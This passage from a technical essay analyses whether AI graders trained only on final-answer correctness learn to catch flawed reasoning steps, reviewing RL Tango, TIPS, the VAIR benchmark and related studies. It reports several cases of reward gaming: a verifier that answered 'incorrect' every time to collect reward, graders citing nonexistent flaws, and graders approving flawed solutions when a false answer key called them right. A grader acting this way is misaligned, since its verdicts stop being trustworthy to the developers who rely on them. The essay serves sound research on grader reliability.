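| Flags step 1, verdict "incorrect" | 2 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Flags step 1, but accepts the answer, verdict "correct" | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |

A filter by verdict would drop the two rejections, and GRPO also trains the grader not to write them. But the check that flags step 1 and still accepts the answer earns the full reward, so a grader could keep flagging the step if it learned to judge the reasoning separately from the answer. Whether it can do that depends on what the developers ask the grader to judge in its verdict.

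The grader also learns nothing under GRPO when all its checks of a solution reach the same verdict. If all eight checks had rejected Ann's solution, every reward would equal the average and every advantage would be 0. So when a grader is already sure that a solution has a flaw, training on that solution doesn't push the grader to change its verdict.

### A grader trained alongside a solver

*RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training a solver and a verifier, each with 7 billion parameters. The solver is rewarded for right answers and for steps the verifier marks correct. The verifier marks every step "correct" or "incorrect" and then gives an overall verdict. It is rewarded when that verdict matches the answer check, and receives a smaller reward for following the format. The verifier is prompted to judge both the solution and the final answer, so a consistent verifier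 would have to reject Ann's solution and lose the larger reward.

Early in training, the verifier began answering "incorrect" every time, which usually earned the reward without any reading because the solver still got most problems wrong. Zha and colleagues fixed this by weighting each outcome in inverse proportion to the square root of its count. With 90 wrong answers and 10 right ones, each right-answer solution counts three times as much as a wrong-answer one. The reweighting reduces the benefit of repeating one verdict, but a verifier can still earn full reward by working out the answer and ignoring the steps.

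The trained verifier averaged an F1 of 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size and family prompted as a judge. The verifier also beat a prompted 72-billion-parameter math model on the benchmark's two hardest sources, although not on average. Zha and colleagues call the result the best among models of its size, but they don't compare it with the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter graders, which scored 56.5 when trained on human labels and 73.5 when trained on filtered ones.

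The solver's results are indirect evidence that the step judgments were useful. It averaged 46.1% accuracy on five math benchmarks, compared with 37.0% when it trained on final answers alone. But these benchmarks measure only whether final answers are right, so a value model's scores could have helped in the same way.

Zha and colleagues measured the step judgments directly, using a task in which a program can label every step. The solver takes the last letter of each word in a list and joins the letters, so "cat, dog, bird" gives "tgd". After a short supervised warm-up, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter solver and verifier with the same rewards as before. The verifier's F1 rose for both steps and final verdicts on test lists slightly longer than the training lists. When they froze the solver, the verifier soon stopped improving, probably because it no longer saw new kinds of mistakes.

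This shows that a verifier can learn to judge steps from final verdicts. But every letter the solver takes goes into the answer, so a solver that takes the wrong letter from "dog" will get the wrong answer unless it corrects itself while joining the letters. Solvers therefore almost never reach the right answer for wrong reasons, so judging the steps almost never conflicts with predicting the answer.

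A matching verdict can also come from a bad check. In one example from *RL Tango*, the problem is to count the integers n for which the square root of (log n² − (log n)²) / (log n − 3) is real. The solver answers 1,000, but the correct answer is 901. Its first mistake is in step 12, where it gets the sign of the fraction wrong for log n between 0 and 1. The verifier objects one step earlier, to a harmless list of intervals, because it confuses log n with n and reasons that an integer can't lie between 0 and 1. Its verdict of "incorrect" would still have earned the reward, since the final answer was wrong.

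Even with better labels, a grader can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a verifier to match the scores that experts gave to proofs, so a flawed proof isn't labeled correct just because its final answer is right. But the verifier can still earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and citing flaws that don't exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2* therefore adds a second model that checks whether the cited flaws exist and justify the score, and includes its judgment in the verifier's reward.

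Outcome rewards seem to improve the verifier's written criticism as well as its verdicts. *STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a solver and verifier much as *RL Tango* does, but gives the solver the verifier's written comments instead of step scores. During training, GPT-5's ratings of the comments rose from 0.08 to 0.68 for locating errors and from 0.12 to 0.75 for helpfulness. The solver uses the comments only to retry problems it got wrong, so their value to it doesn't depend on catching flawed reasoning that led to a right answer.

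### A separate label for the answer

The strongest results come from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), which uses a method called Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS). The grader first writes out its reasoning about the solution. It then labels each step 1 if the step is valid and 0 if it is wrong, unsupported or dependent on an earlier mistake. Finally, it gives a separate label for whether the final answer is correct. The reward is 1 if the answer label is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels.

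The method relies on step checking often being a good way to judge the answer. In one example, a solution evaluates 0 raised to a huge power as 1, using the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. An untrained model identifies that the rule was applied backwards and marks the answer wrong. Checks like this tend to earn rewards, so training should make them more common.

TIPS also has an advantage over *RL Tango* that Fan and colleagues don't discuss. Because the last label covers only the answer, a grader can mark both of Ann's steps 0 and her answer 1, and earn the full reward without approving flawed reasoning. But the grader isn't rewarded for catching the flaws, and one that usually infers a wrong answer from a wrong step may learn to flag fewer steps.

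Fan and colleagues trained graders on 3,200 solutions to MATH training problems, in batches of 32, so training took only about 100 steps. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers, the average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 60.3 to 85.2. The best of the other trained graders they tested, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Qwen team, scored 78.3. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9.

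They compared TIPS with two older methods that learn step scores from final answers, AutoPSV and ImplicitPRM (their name for the implicit process rewards of Yuan and colleagues). The comparison used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the non-thinking version of the same model.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Solutions with outcome labels | ProcessBench, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted as a judge | 0 | 63.8 |
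| TIPS | 3,200 | 77.7 |
| AutoPSV | 3,200 | 28.6 |
| AutoPSV | 197,000 | 45.3 |
| ImplicitPRM | 3,200 | 26.7 |
| ImplicitPRM | 197,000 | 41.5 |

The two older methods, AutoPSV and ImplicitPRM, produced graders that performed well below the untrained model, even with about 60 times as much data as TIPS. All three methods used the same kind of labels, so the difference must come from how the graders use them. The AutoPSV and ImplicitPRM graders score steps without writing anything first, while TIPS lets the grader reason about the solution before judging it.

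In another experiment that supports this explanation, Fan and colleagues told the model to output only the labels, with no written reasoning. Training raised its F1 by only 0.7 points from 47.5, compared with a gain of 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning. But the label-only model gave nearly the same output every time, so most groups of checks must have been close to unanimous, leaving the model little to learn from in GRPO training. The experiment shows that learning from this reward requires varied checks, but not what a label-only grader would learn if its outputs varied.

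Some of the improvement may have little to do with judging steps. The thinking model was much better than the other version at competition math (80.0% against 53.3% on AIME 2026), yet it started with a lower ProcessBench score. Its initial step labels may have understated how well it could already assess the solutions. Khalifa and colleagues saw a similar jump when their small grader learned to finish its critiques in the required format. The Best-of-8 results fit this reading, because before training, the thinking model already picked right answers 72.8% of the time, and training raised this only to 73.3%.

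Two annotators with doctoral-level training checked the non-thinking version's written reasoning on 60 ProcessBench solutions. The grader located the first error in 47 of them and explained it accurately in 38 of those 47. The other nine, about one in five, had faulty explanations but would still count as successes on a benchmark that scores only error locations.

### Is the grader just better at solving the problems?

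A grader could predict whether an answer is right by solving the problem itself. To test whether better problem-solving explained the gains from TIPS, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve problems, rewarding right answers. The model's ProcessBench F1 was 63.8 before training, 62.8 after this training, and 77.7 after TIPS. TIPS also left the model's own problem-solving score on AIME 2026 unchanged and lowered its score on another competition.

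*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports a related effect in models trained to solve problems with rewards for final results. The models got better at judging their own work from the final answer alone, but could get worse at judging it from the full reasoning. On math and coding tasks, they still judged more accurately when they saw the reasoning.

These results make it unlikely that TIPS works by improving the model's mathematics, but they don't rule out that the grader learned to make more use of the mathematics it already knew. It could solve the problem, compare its answer with the solution's and, if they differ, look back for the step where the solution went wrong. That would be a good way to find errors in solutions with wrong answers, and it would approve Ann's solution.

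### When better verdicts stop improving the step labels

In most of the training runs that Fan and colleagues tracked, step judgments improved along with outcome predictions. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then fell, even though its outcome predictions improved quickly. Fan and colleagues suggest that it learned a shortcut for judging whether a solution was wrong without properly identifying the faulty step. This is direct evidence that training on verdicts can damage a step grader, although we can't tell from F1 which kinds of error the grader stopped finding.

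A related model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs didn't have this problem. Its outcome accuracy and F1 both rose and then leveled off. Fan and colleagues conclude that TIPS works best with models that already tend to check solutions step by step. They recommend stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the written checks start getting shorter, because developers can see both signs without step labels.

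The gains were also smaller for agents, which search the web, call software tools or talk to customers over many turns. The test measured how often the grader found the first faulty action. Across three models, the average rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points, though one model got 3.2 points worse on one of the four sets of tasks. An agent can fail without taking any wrong step, because it skipped a necessary action or didn't gather enough evidence. Knowing that it failed therefore helps the grader less in judging the steps it did take.

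### What the theory guarantees

Fan and colleagues also prove that if a written check leads to accurate predictions of the outcome, it must contain some information about the steps. In their theorem, A is again the correctness of the final answer, Y is the true step labels, Z is the written check, and R is the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts writing. The prediction of A is wrong with probability e, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with that probability.

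The proof has two parts. Before the model writes anything, the uncertainty about the answer is H(A | R). Someone who has both R and Z can read off the model's prediction, and by a standard result called Fano's inequality, the uncertainty left after that is at most h(e). The check must therefore supply the difference:

I(Z; A | R) ≥ H(A | R) − h(e)

The second part connects information about the answer to information about the steps. By the chain rule for information,

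I(Z; Y | R) = I(Z; A | R) + I(Z; Y | A, R) − I(Z; A | Y, R)

The middle term on the right can't be negative, so the proof drops it. The last term can't exceed H(A | Y, R), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when the step labels are known. Combining the two parts gives the bound:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(A | R) − h(e) − H(A | Y, R)

The proof drops the term I(Z; Y | A, R), which measures how much information the check gives about the steps beyond whether the answer is correct. This is the grader's independent information, except that it is also conditioned on R. The bound holds even if this term is zero.

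A grader that writes only "the answer is right" or "the answer is wrong", and is always correct, shows this. Its check Z is the same as A, and its error rate is 0. Its information about the steps is

I(A; Y | R) = H(A | R) − H(A | Y, R)

which is exactly the minimum that the bound requires. The theorem is therefore compatible with a pure answer predictor. This grader does carry information about the steps, but only because wrong answers imply wrong steps.

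Right answers with wrong reasons also weaken the bound, because they leave the answer uncertain even when the step labels are known. We can roughly estimate the size of this effect from ProcessBench's counts by ignoring R and letting Y record only whether the solution is sound. A perfect answer predictor is guaranteed to remove at least 0.89 of the 1.00 bits of uncertainty about soundness on GSM8K, but only 0.30 of the 0.80 bits on Omni-MATH. The guarantee is strongest on easy problems, where checking the answer already reveals nearly everything about soundness and a step grader has little to add.

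Another difficulty is that information theory counts everything R determines, however hard it is to work out. If R preserves the full text of the problem and solution, it already determines whether the answer is right, so H(A | R) is 0 and the bound guarantees nothing. Fan and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that R leaves some uncertainty about the answer, which is reasonable if R is a compressed summary. But the benefit of writing out a check probably comes from the extra computation, which the theorem doesn't measure.

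The experiments are better evidence than the theorem because the TIPS graders can usually identify the wrong step, which an answer predictor that writes one sentence can't do.

### What can an F1 of 85.2 hide?

Neither Fan and colleagues nor Zha and colleagues report separate results for flawed solutions with right answers. The average F1 can't substitute for those results, because a grader that approves every solution with a right answer can still average about 89, which is higher than TIPS's average.

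The scores for each source are more informative. The first row below shows that hypothetical grader's F1 on each one, calculated from ProcessBench's counts.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all right answers, finds every other error | 98.3 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 79.4 |
| TIPS with Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 |

On Omni-MATH, TIPS scored 80.0, slightly higher than a grader could score without catching any errors in solutions that reach the right answer. That score requires finding the exact first error in at least 506 of the 759 flawed solutions, and only 500 of the 759 have wrong answers. TIPS therefore found the first error in at least six of the 259 flawed solutions with right answers.

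The true number is probably much higher than six, because six assumes that the grader made no mistakes on any other solution. Suppose it accepted 90% of the error-free solutions and found 90% of the errors behind wrong answers. It would then have needed to find about 96 of the 259 errors behind right answers, or 37%. These rates are invented, but any realistic ones lead to a similar conclusion. At least one grader rewarded only for predicting answers can therefore catch a fair number of solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

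The calculation doesn't show whether training made the grader better or worse at catching these flaws. The untrained model may have caught at least as many while doing worse on everything else. Testing the model on the 521 right-answer cases before and after training would settle the question without new labels.

### Finding a hidden error from one label

Other methods get step scores from final answers without having the grader write anything. They treat each step's validity as a hidden quantity and choose a rule that connects it to the outcome. That rule determines what the grader learns from a right answer.

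The weakest-link model from Jia and colleagues assumes that a solution ends correctly if and only if all its steps are valid. If pₜ is the estimated probability that an error has occurred by step t, the prediction for the whole solution is a weighted average:

p = Σ wₜpₜ, with wₜ proportional to exp(pₜ / α)

The temperature α controls how much the highest probabilities dominate the weighted average. For a solution with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the average is 0.54 when α = 1 and 0.87 when α = 0.2. As α approaches 0, the average approaches the maximum, the rule that had turned Jia and colleagues' first grader into an outcome reward model. Higher temperatures helped on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH but hurt on GSM8K. Jia and colleagues explain that spreading the blame over more steps catches more errors but also penalizes sound steps that happen to appear in failed solutions.

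Jia and colleagues prove that, at a low enough temperature, the grader with the lowest expected loss labels every step correctly. The proof requires that sound steps don't appear too much more often in failed solutions than in successful ones. It also relies on the weakest-link assumption, which Ann's solution breaks. Because her answer is right, her solution is labeled "no error", and the loss is lowest when the grader gives both of her steps an error probability of 0. They acknowledge that right answers with flawed reasoning violate the assumption, and suggest that future work treat them as label noise. Their detailed results are broken down by whether the solution is flawed, but not by whether its final answer is right.

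*Learning Discriminative Process Reward Models without Step Labels* similarly combines the step scores using a rule that emphasizes low ones, such as the geometric mean. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.43, while the ordinary average is 0.63. But a geometric mean can be close to 1 only if every score is, so a right answer again pushes up the score of every step, including Ann's first.

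*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* loosens the assumption. Its grader estimates two probabilities for each step: the chance that the step breaks a valid argument and the chance that it repairs a broken one. If gₜ is the probability that the argument is valid after step t, bₜ the chance of a break and rₜ the chance of a repair, then

gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)rₜ

The outcome label applies only to the last g, the estimated probability that the argument is valid after the final step. Suppose Ben writes "3 × 12 = 38" in step 1 and corrects it to 36 in step 2. If the grader estimates a 90% chance that step 1 breaks the argument (b₁ = 0.9), the argument has a 10% chance of being valid after that step. If step 2 has a 5% chance of breaking a valid argument (b₂ = 0.05) and an 80% chance of repairing a broken one (r₂ = 0.8), the probability of validity rises to about 82%.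 The grader can therefore flag Ben's mistake and still predict a right answer.

However, Ann never corrects her mistake, so her argument is still invalid, but it is labeled valid because her final answer is right. The grader can fit that label only by missing the error or imagining a correction. The method allows for corrected errors but not for uncorrected ones that happen to leave the final answer right, which may be why its developers chose outcome data already filtered to remove such cases.

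Outcome labels still improved the grader's average F1 on ProcessBench. It scored 58.3 with a fifth of PRM800K's human step labels alone, 56.2 with outcome labels alone, and 65.8 with both. The score with both fell to 61.8 when the developers prevented the outcome labels from influencing the earlier steps. A value model in the style of Yu and colleagues scored only 37.6.

Another experiment suggests that having a single label per solution isn't the main obstacle. Jia and colleagues took a dataset of solutions to questions in fields such as law, physics and psychology, and reduced its step labels to one label per solution, recording whether it contained any error, whatever its final answer. A grader trained on these labels had an F1 of 46.0, compared with 49.5 for one trained on all the step labels. The questions were multiple-choice, so flawed solutions should often have reached the right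 answer by luck, but they were still labelled as containing errors. Training a third grader on whether the final answers to the same questions were correct would have shown how much performance is lost when such solutions are labelled as sound.

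## Do current graders catch flawed reasoning behind a correct answer?

A grader can score well on ProcessBench and still miss every flawed solution with a correct answer, so a direct test should consist of such solutions. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning). Its 1,001 test cases were made by planting flaws in sound solutions to math problems without changing the final answers. The best of nine reasoning models caught 83% of the flawed solutions and the worst caught 25%. The best of the trained step graders caught 68%.

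### Four planted flaws

In one problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. How far does he travel between stops? The altered solution calculates that 60 − 20 = 40 miles are left after the first stop, then gives 25 miles as the answer. This is correct, but the 15 miles never appear in the solution. DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap but gave the solution full marks, on the grounds that the student must have subtracted the 15 without writing it down.

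That is a missing step, one of four flaws in the dataset.

| Flaw | How Sun and colleagues made it | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | A language model wrote a solution that asserts the answer instead of deriving it | 256 |
| Missing premise | They deleted a necessary fact from the problem but kept the solution that uses it | 258 |
| Missing step | They deleted a necessary step from the solution | 228 |
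| Shuffled steps | They put the steps in random order | 259 |

There are also two control sets of 861 solutions each, one of sound solutions with right answers and one of flawed solutions with wrong answers. Graders gave each solution between 0 and 3 points, and any grade below 3 counted as catching a flaw. A grader could therefore get credit even if it deducted a point for the wrong reason.

### How models and people scored

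All nine reasoning models solved at least 94.7% of the problems themselves. Sun and colleagues also tested 195 people recruited online, who each solved three problems and graded nine solutions.

| Grader | Caught flaws behind right answers | Caught flaws behind wrong answers | Accepted sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 25.2% | at least 97.4% | 90.5–96.6% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% | at least 97.4% | 90.5–96.6% |
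| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% | 99.9% | 90.5–96.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% | at least 97.4% | 90.5–96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| People | 74.5% | 80.3% | 83.1% |

(The ranges cover all nine reasoning models.)

People did only 6.3 points worse at catching flawed reasoning behind correct answers than at solving the problems (80.8%). But they worked only on grade-school problems, while the models also graded competition problems, which were harder for them.

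Even o1 responded to more than the final answer. Among solutions with right answers, it marked down 25.2% of the flawed ones and at most 9.5% of the sound ones. To convert these rates into bits of independent information, suppose that half of the solutions with right answers are sound and half are flawed. Knowing only that the answer is right then leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a solution is sound. A verdict from o1 would remove between 0.03 and 0.08 bits of that uncertainty, one from the Qwen step grader 0.17, one from a typical person 0.26, and one from Claude Fable 5 at least 0.44.

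Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the filtered 7-billion-parameter grader from Zhang and colleagues, located about half of the errors behind right answers in ProcessBench. Sun and colleagues tested it along with its 72-billion-parameter version, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM, and Jev, a model that grades whole solutions. The four caught between 41.6% and 67.8% of the flaws. The developers of all three step graders had filtered their training data by error location. We can't tell from these scores whether the filter helped or hurt, because there is no unfiltered version to compare.

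### Which flaws get through?

The four judgment models caught 74% to 91% of the circular solutions but only 18% to 49% of those with a missing step, with the Qwen 7B grader at the top of both ranges. Most of the reasoning models also caught circular reasoning, but many struggled with shuffled steps and all did poorly on missing steps.

The grader flagged 49% of solutions with a missing step and 20.7% of sound solutions, so it was more than twice as likely to flag a solution with a missing step. Sun and colleagues describe the 49% as roughly chance, but the right baseline is the rate for sound solutions, not a coin flip.

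The grader's high score at detecting circular reasoning is evidence that it isn't simply a value model. A circular solution states the right answer, so a value model should accept it. But the circular solutions are also strangely worded. One uses a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to explain why a boy has 20 toy trucks, and a grader might reject such wording without checking the argument.

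It is less clear that the other flaws are always errors. Everything in the solution about Henry's trip is true, and many teachers would give it full marks. The grading instructions penalize "logical leaps", but none of their six worked examples shows a missing step, though one shows shuffled steps and another an invented premise. People caught only about half of the missing steps too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) labels physics solutions under rules that count an omitted derivation as an error only if it leads to a false statement.

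The missing-premise cases have a different problem. Removing a necessary fact leaves the question with no definite answer, so the "right answer" is right only for the original question. A grader that tried to solve the altered question should notice that it has no definite answer, without checking any steps.

None of the four flaws is a false calculation like Ann's 2 + 2. VAIR is therefore a good test of whether graders notice gaps and disorder, but a weaker test of whether they catch false steps that happen to lead to right answers.

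The difference in flaws also complicates the comparison with wrong answers. The wrong-answer solutions contain ordinary mistakes, such as bad arithmetic or the wrong formula, which may be easier to detect. On those solutions, the step grader's lowest score so far fell below 0.5, on average, before the halfway point. The grader hadn't yet reached the final answer, so something else usually caused the low score.

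(The writing style may have helped as well. When Sun and colleagues made 240 wrong-answer solutions that imitated the style of the originals, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 88.8%, down from 97.4% on the main set. The other four models they retested still caught at least 93%.)

Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons why step graders miss these flaws. The graders may judge each step too much in isolation, or Monte Carlo labels may have taught them to accept gaps that a strong completer can fill. The second explanation would connect VAIR to the effects of final answers on training labels, but it is a conjecture because they didn't compare graders trained on different labels. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) offers another explanation that doesn't involve final answers. Even failed solutions often contain many correct steps before the first error, so training data contain more positive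 labels than negative ones, and graders learn to score plausible steps too highly.

### Do the models register flaws that they approve?

A model might process a flaw internally and still give the solution full marks. To investigate this, Sun and colleagues trained linear probes on four open models. These simple classifiers used a model's internal activations at the end of the solution, before the model started its evaluation, to predict whether the reasoning was sound.

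Sun and colleagues first trained the probe only on sound solutions that the model had approved and flawed ones it had rejected. In GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on new cases of the same kind. Its accuracy fell below 50% on flawed solutions that the model had approved. They conclude that a correct final answer can corrupt the model's representation of flawed reasoning.

But the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead. In its training cases, the verdict always matched the truth, so a probe that predicted the verdict would have fit them perfectly. Such a probe would have been wrong on every flawed solution that the model approved. The probe may also have relied on style, since the detection rates imply that about two-fifths of the flawed solutions GPT-oss-20B caught were circular, and circular solutions use distinctive language.

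Agreement filtering creates the same kind of ambiguity. The probe is only an analogy, though, because Sun and colleagues selected its training cases for agreement with the actual soundness of the reasoning, while agreement filtering selects for agreement with the final answer. All of the probe's cases had correct answers, so it couldn't have learned to rely on answer correctness.

They also trained a probe on all cases, including the flawed solutions that the model had approved. In GPT-oss-20B, the probe's accuracy on those approved solutions was still near chance overall, but varied widely by type of flaw. The table compares how often the models' verdicts and the probes detected each type.

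| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B, verdict | GPT-oss-20B, probe | Qwen3-235B, verdict | Qwen3-235B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% | 73.2% | 78.0% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 56.9% | 37.5% | 70.0% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 92.5% |

GPT-oss-20B's verdict missed 77.2% of the shuffled solutions, while the probe missed 16%. If both rates describe the same solutions, the probe detected at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that the verdict missed. The model's activations therefore contained information about the disorder that its verdict didn't use. But the activations may have represented the steps as out of order without representing this as a mistake, just as many human readers would notice the disorder and consider it harmless.

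### Does a right answer hide the flaw?

Sun and colleagues blame an *answer confirmation bias*, in which a model works out the right answer, finds it in the solution, and then overlooks or excuses the flaws. They used another language model to classify the graders' written reasoning, or summaries of it, and found this pattern often. The classifications agreed with human ones only about three-quarters of the time, and some were debatable. For example, Sun and colleagues fault GPT-6 Astra for excusing a circular solution to the toy truck problem, in which a boy has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. But that solution validly checks the answer by stating that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60.

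They then used causal patching to test the effect of the answer directly. For each flawed solution that a model had approved, they made a copy with the answer changed by one, such as from 9 hours to 10. They ran the model on the copy and saved its activations at the position of the answer. Then they ran it on the original solution and swapped in the saved activations, so the text still contained 9 but the model processed the answer as 10.

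The swap changed the verdict from "correct" to "incorrect" in 52.2% of cases for Qwen3-4B, 55.6% for GPT-oss-20B, 80.5% for Qwen3-0.6B and 85.6% for Qwen3-235B. Just changing the number in the text had a similar effect.

This shows that the verdicts depend on the answer, but any good grader's verdict should. A grader that had missed the planted flaw for an unrelated reason would also reject the solution once its answer looked wrong. In one example, GPT-oss-20B approved an empty argument about simplifying an algebraic expression. After the swap, it rejected the solution because one coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and the quoted reasoning didn't mention the empty argument. To show that the correct answer had kept the model from noticing the flaw, Sun and colleagues would need to count how often the model named the planted flaw after the swap.

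Yeadon and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They collected 237 solutions that three leading models had written to 79 hard physics questions, and had physicists and language models identify the first false step in each. Other models then checked the solutions, sometimes given the correct answer and sometimes not.

In one test, seven of these checkers received solutions with wrong answers, along with a false answer key that listed those answers as correct. They flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they had no answer. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions without an answer key and 19% with the false one.

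Checkers without an answer key correctly identified the first wrong step in 177 cases. When the same checkers received the true answer, they approved only 2 of those solutions. With the false key, they approved 98, or 55%. They could find the mistakes, but often approved the solutions anyway when told that the answer was right.

Some of this is reasonable, because someone who trusts an answer key has grounds to doubt their own objection. But the instructions warned the checkers that a solution can reach the correct answer through a false step. The effect also worked in reverse. When a false key contradicted a sound solution, the checkers flagged the solution 58 points more often than with the true key, and in 83% of the new flags they blamed a step before the conclusion. Rahman and colleagues suspected this kind of anchoring in judges that had seen the reference answer.

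### Errors that nobody planted

Of the 237 physics solutions, 24 had a right answer but contained an error the model had made on its own. Without an answer key, the eight checkers flagged an average of about 52% of these, but they also flagged 34.5% of the sound solutions.

Giving the graders the correct answer raised their average detection rate by 29.9 points on solutions with wrong answers, but the rate fell by 8.3 points on the 24 with right answers (the 95% confidence interval runs from a 19.6-point drop to a 3-point gain). Yeadon and colleagues also calculated balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones accepted, so guessing scores 50%. On solutions with right answers, balanced accuracy was 58.6% when the graders weren't given the correct answer and 59.7% when they were.

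By contrast, a program that only compared final answers with the key would have a balanced accuracy of 88.8% on the whole dataset but catch none of the 24 errors. The best of the eight checkers without the key, Claude Fable 5, scored 84.4%. Its published rates imply that it flagged between 7 and 12 of the 24 errors, or at most about half, compared with 83% of the planted flaws in VAIR.

Most of the 24 errors didn't affect the argument for the answer. Eight were in reasoning that the model later abandoned or corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors too small to change the result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for the answer. In one, the question was whether adding a mute raises or lowers a violin's resonance frequency. The solution argued that the amplitude goes down. The frequency also goes down, so the answer was right.

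Missing a harmless slip may not matter much in practice, which makes the low detection rate less alarming. The labels are also uncertain, since the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24. But filtering by verdict can teach a grader to ignore errors that rarely change the answer.

Models can also fail to recognize bad reasoning that they produced on purpose. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to each give a right answer with a deliberately flawed explanation, and later to judge it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.58, compared with 0.79 when the answer was also wrong. GPT-4o scored 1.00, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.33, and GPT-5 scored −0.05, so newer models weren't always better. A low score could also mean that the model hadn't written a properly flawed explanation.

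In many of these tests, a grader can catch more flaws just by rejecting more solutions. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing a clean solution with a copy that contains one planted error but reaches the same correct answer. The judge should prefer the clean solution, so rejecting everything doesn't help. But some of the planted errors are spelling mistakes, which have little to do with whether the reasoning is valid.

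### Training judges on verdicts alone

Sun and colleagues suspect that training for right answers causes the failures on VAIR, but they didn't vary how any model was trained. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues varied the training of judges that compare two responses to a request.

GPT-5 first broke each human expert's explanation into separate points. Another language model then matched those points with the judge's reasons, pairing each reason with at most one point so that a vague remark couldn't count several times. The share of the expert's points that the judge recovered is its *rationale consistency*. The best of 19 leading models recovered only about 40%.

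They then trained judges with two rewards. The first depended only on whether the judge picked the response that people preferred. The second multiplied the first by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched the expert's. o3-mini's critique of advertising copy, which picked the right response but gave none of the expert's reasons, would earn full reward under the first and nothing under the second.

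| Training | Rationale consistency, general tasks | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

During training, the two judges earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts, but their reasons diverged. A developer who tracked only verdicts would have missed that the judge trained on verdicts alone was giving worse reasons. That judge increasingly praised one response without comparing it with the other, doing so in 62% of its reasons, up from 18% before training. When the reward also covered reasons, the figure was less than 0.1%.

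As expected, rewarding matched reasons produced more of them. Their decline under the verdict-only reward is more informative, because nothing in that reward discouraged good reasons. Judges that gave better reasons also gave better verdicts. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, a 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0% when trained with both rewards and 75.7% when trained on verdicts alone.

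These results seem to conflict with those of Fan and colleagues, whose graders usually got better at locating errors when rewarded only for predicting whether the final answer was correct. Different tasks may explain the difference. Checking the steps helps a grader predict whether a math answer is right, but a judge choosing between two responses can do better than chance by using superficial cues such as length or formatting, without checking the content.

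## What happens over repeated rounds of retraining?

A developer can run the filter more than once. The retrained grader scores a new batch of solutions, the filter keeps those where its verdict matches the answer check, and the developer trains the next grader on them. Each grader therefore affects the next one's training data. Nobody appears to have tested the effect directly by putting one step grader through several rounds of verdict filtering and counting how many flawed solutions with right answers it still catches after each. The existing evidence is indirect, and some of it consists only of calculations.

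Filtering a model's own reasoning by its result goes back to STaR (2022), in which a language model wrote out reasoning for a set of questions, trained on the reasoning that led to right answers, and repeated the process. Self-Taught Evaluators (2024) did the same for judges, keeping a written judgment if it picked the response already known to be better.

### Confirmation bias

Both methods are related to pseudo-labeling, in which a model labels new data and then trains on those labels as if a person had supplied them. The well-known danger is confirmation bias. If an image classifier confidently mislabels a husky as a wolf, the photo enters the training data with that label, and the next version is even more confident in the mistake. Han, Yao and colleagues explain in *Co-teaching* (2018) that the errors accumulate because the model's biases determine which examples it trains on.

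An answer key prevents much of this. In the example of 1,000 solutions, it removed 104 of the grader's mistakes. But among flawed solutions with right answers, it kept the grader's labels for the 60 whose flaws the grader missed and removed the labels for the 60 whose flaws it caught. Plain pseudo-labeling would have kept both groups, so the answer key makes confirmation bias worse for these solutions.

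### The thousand solutions, round two

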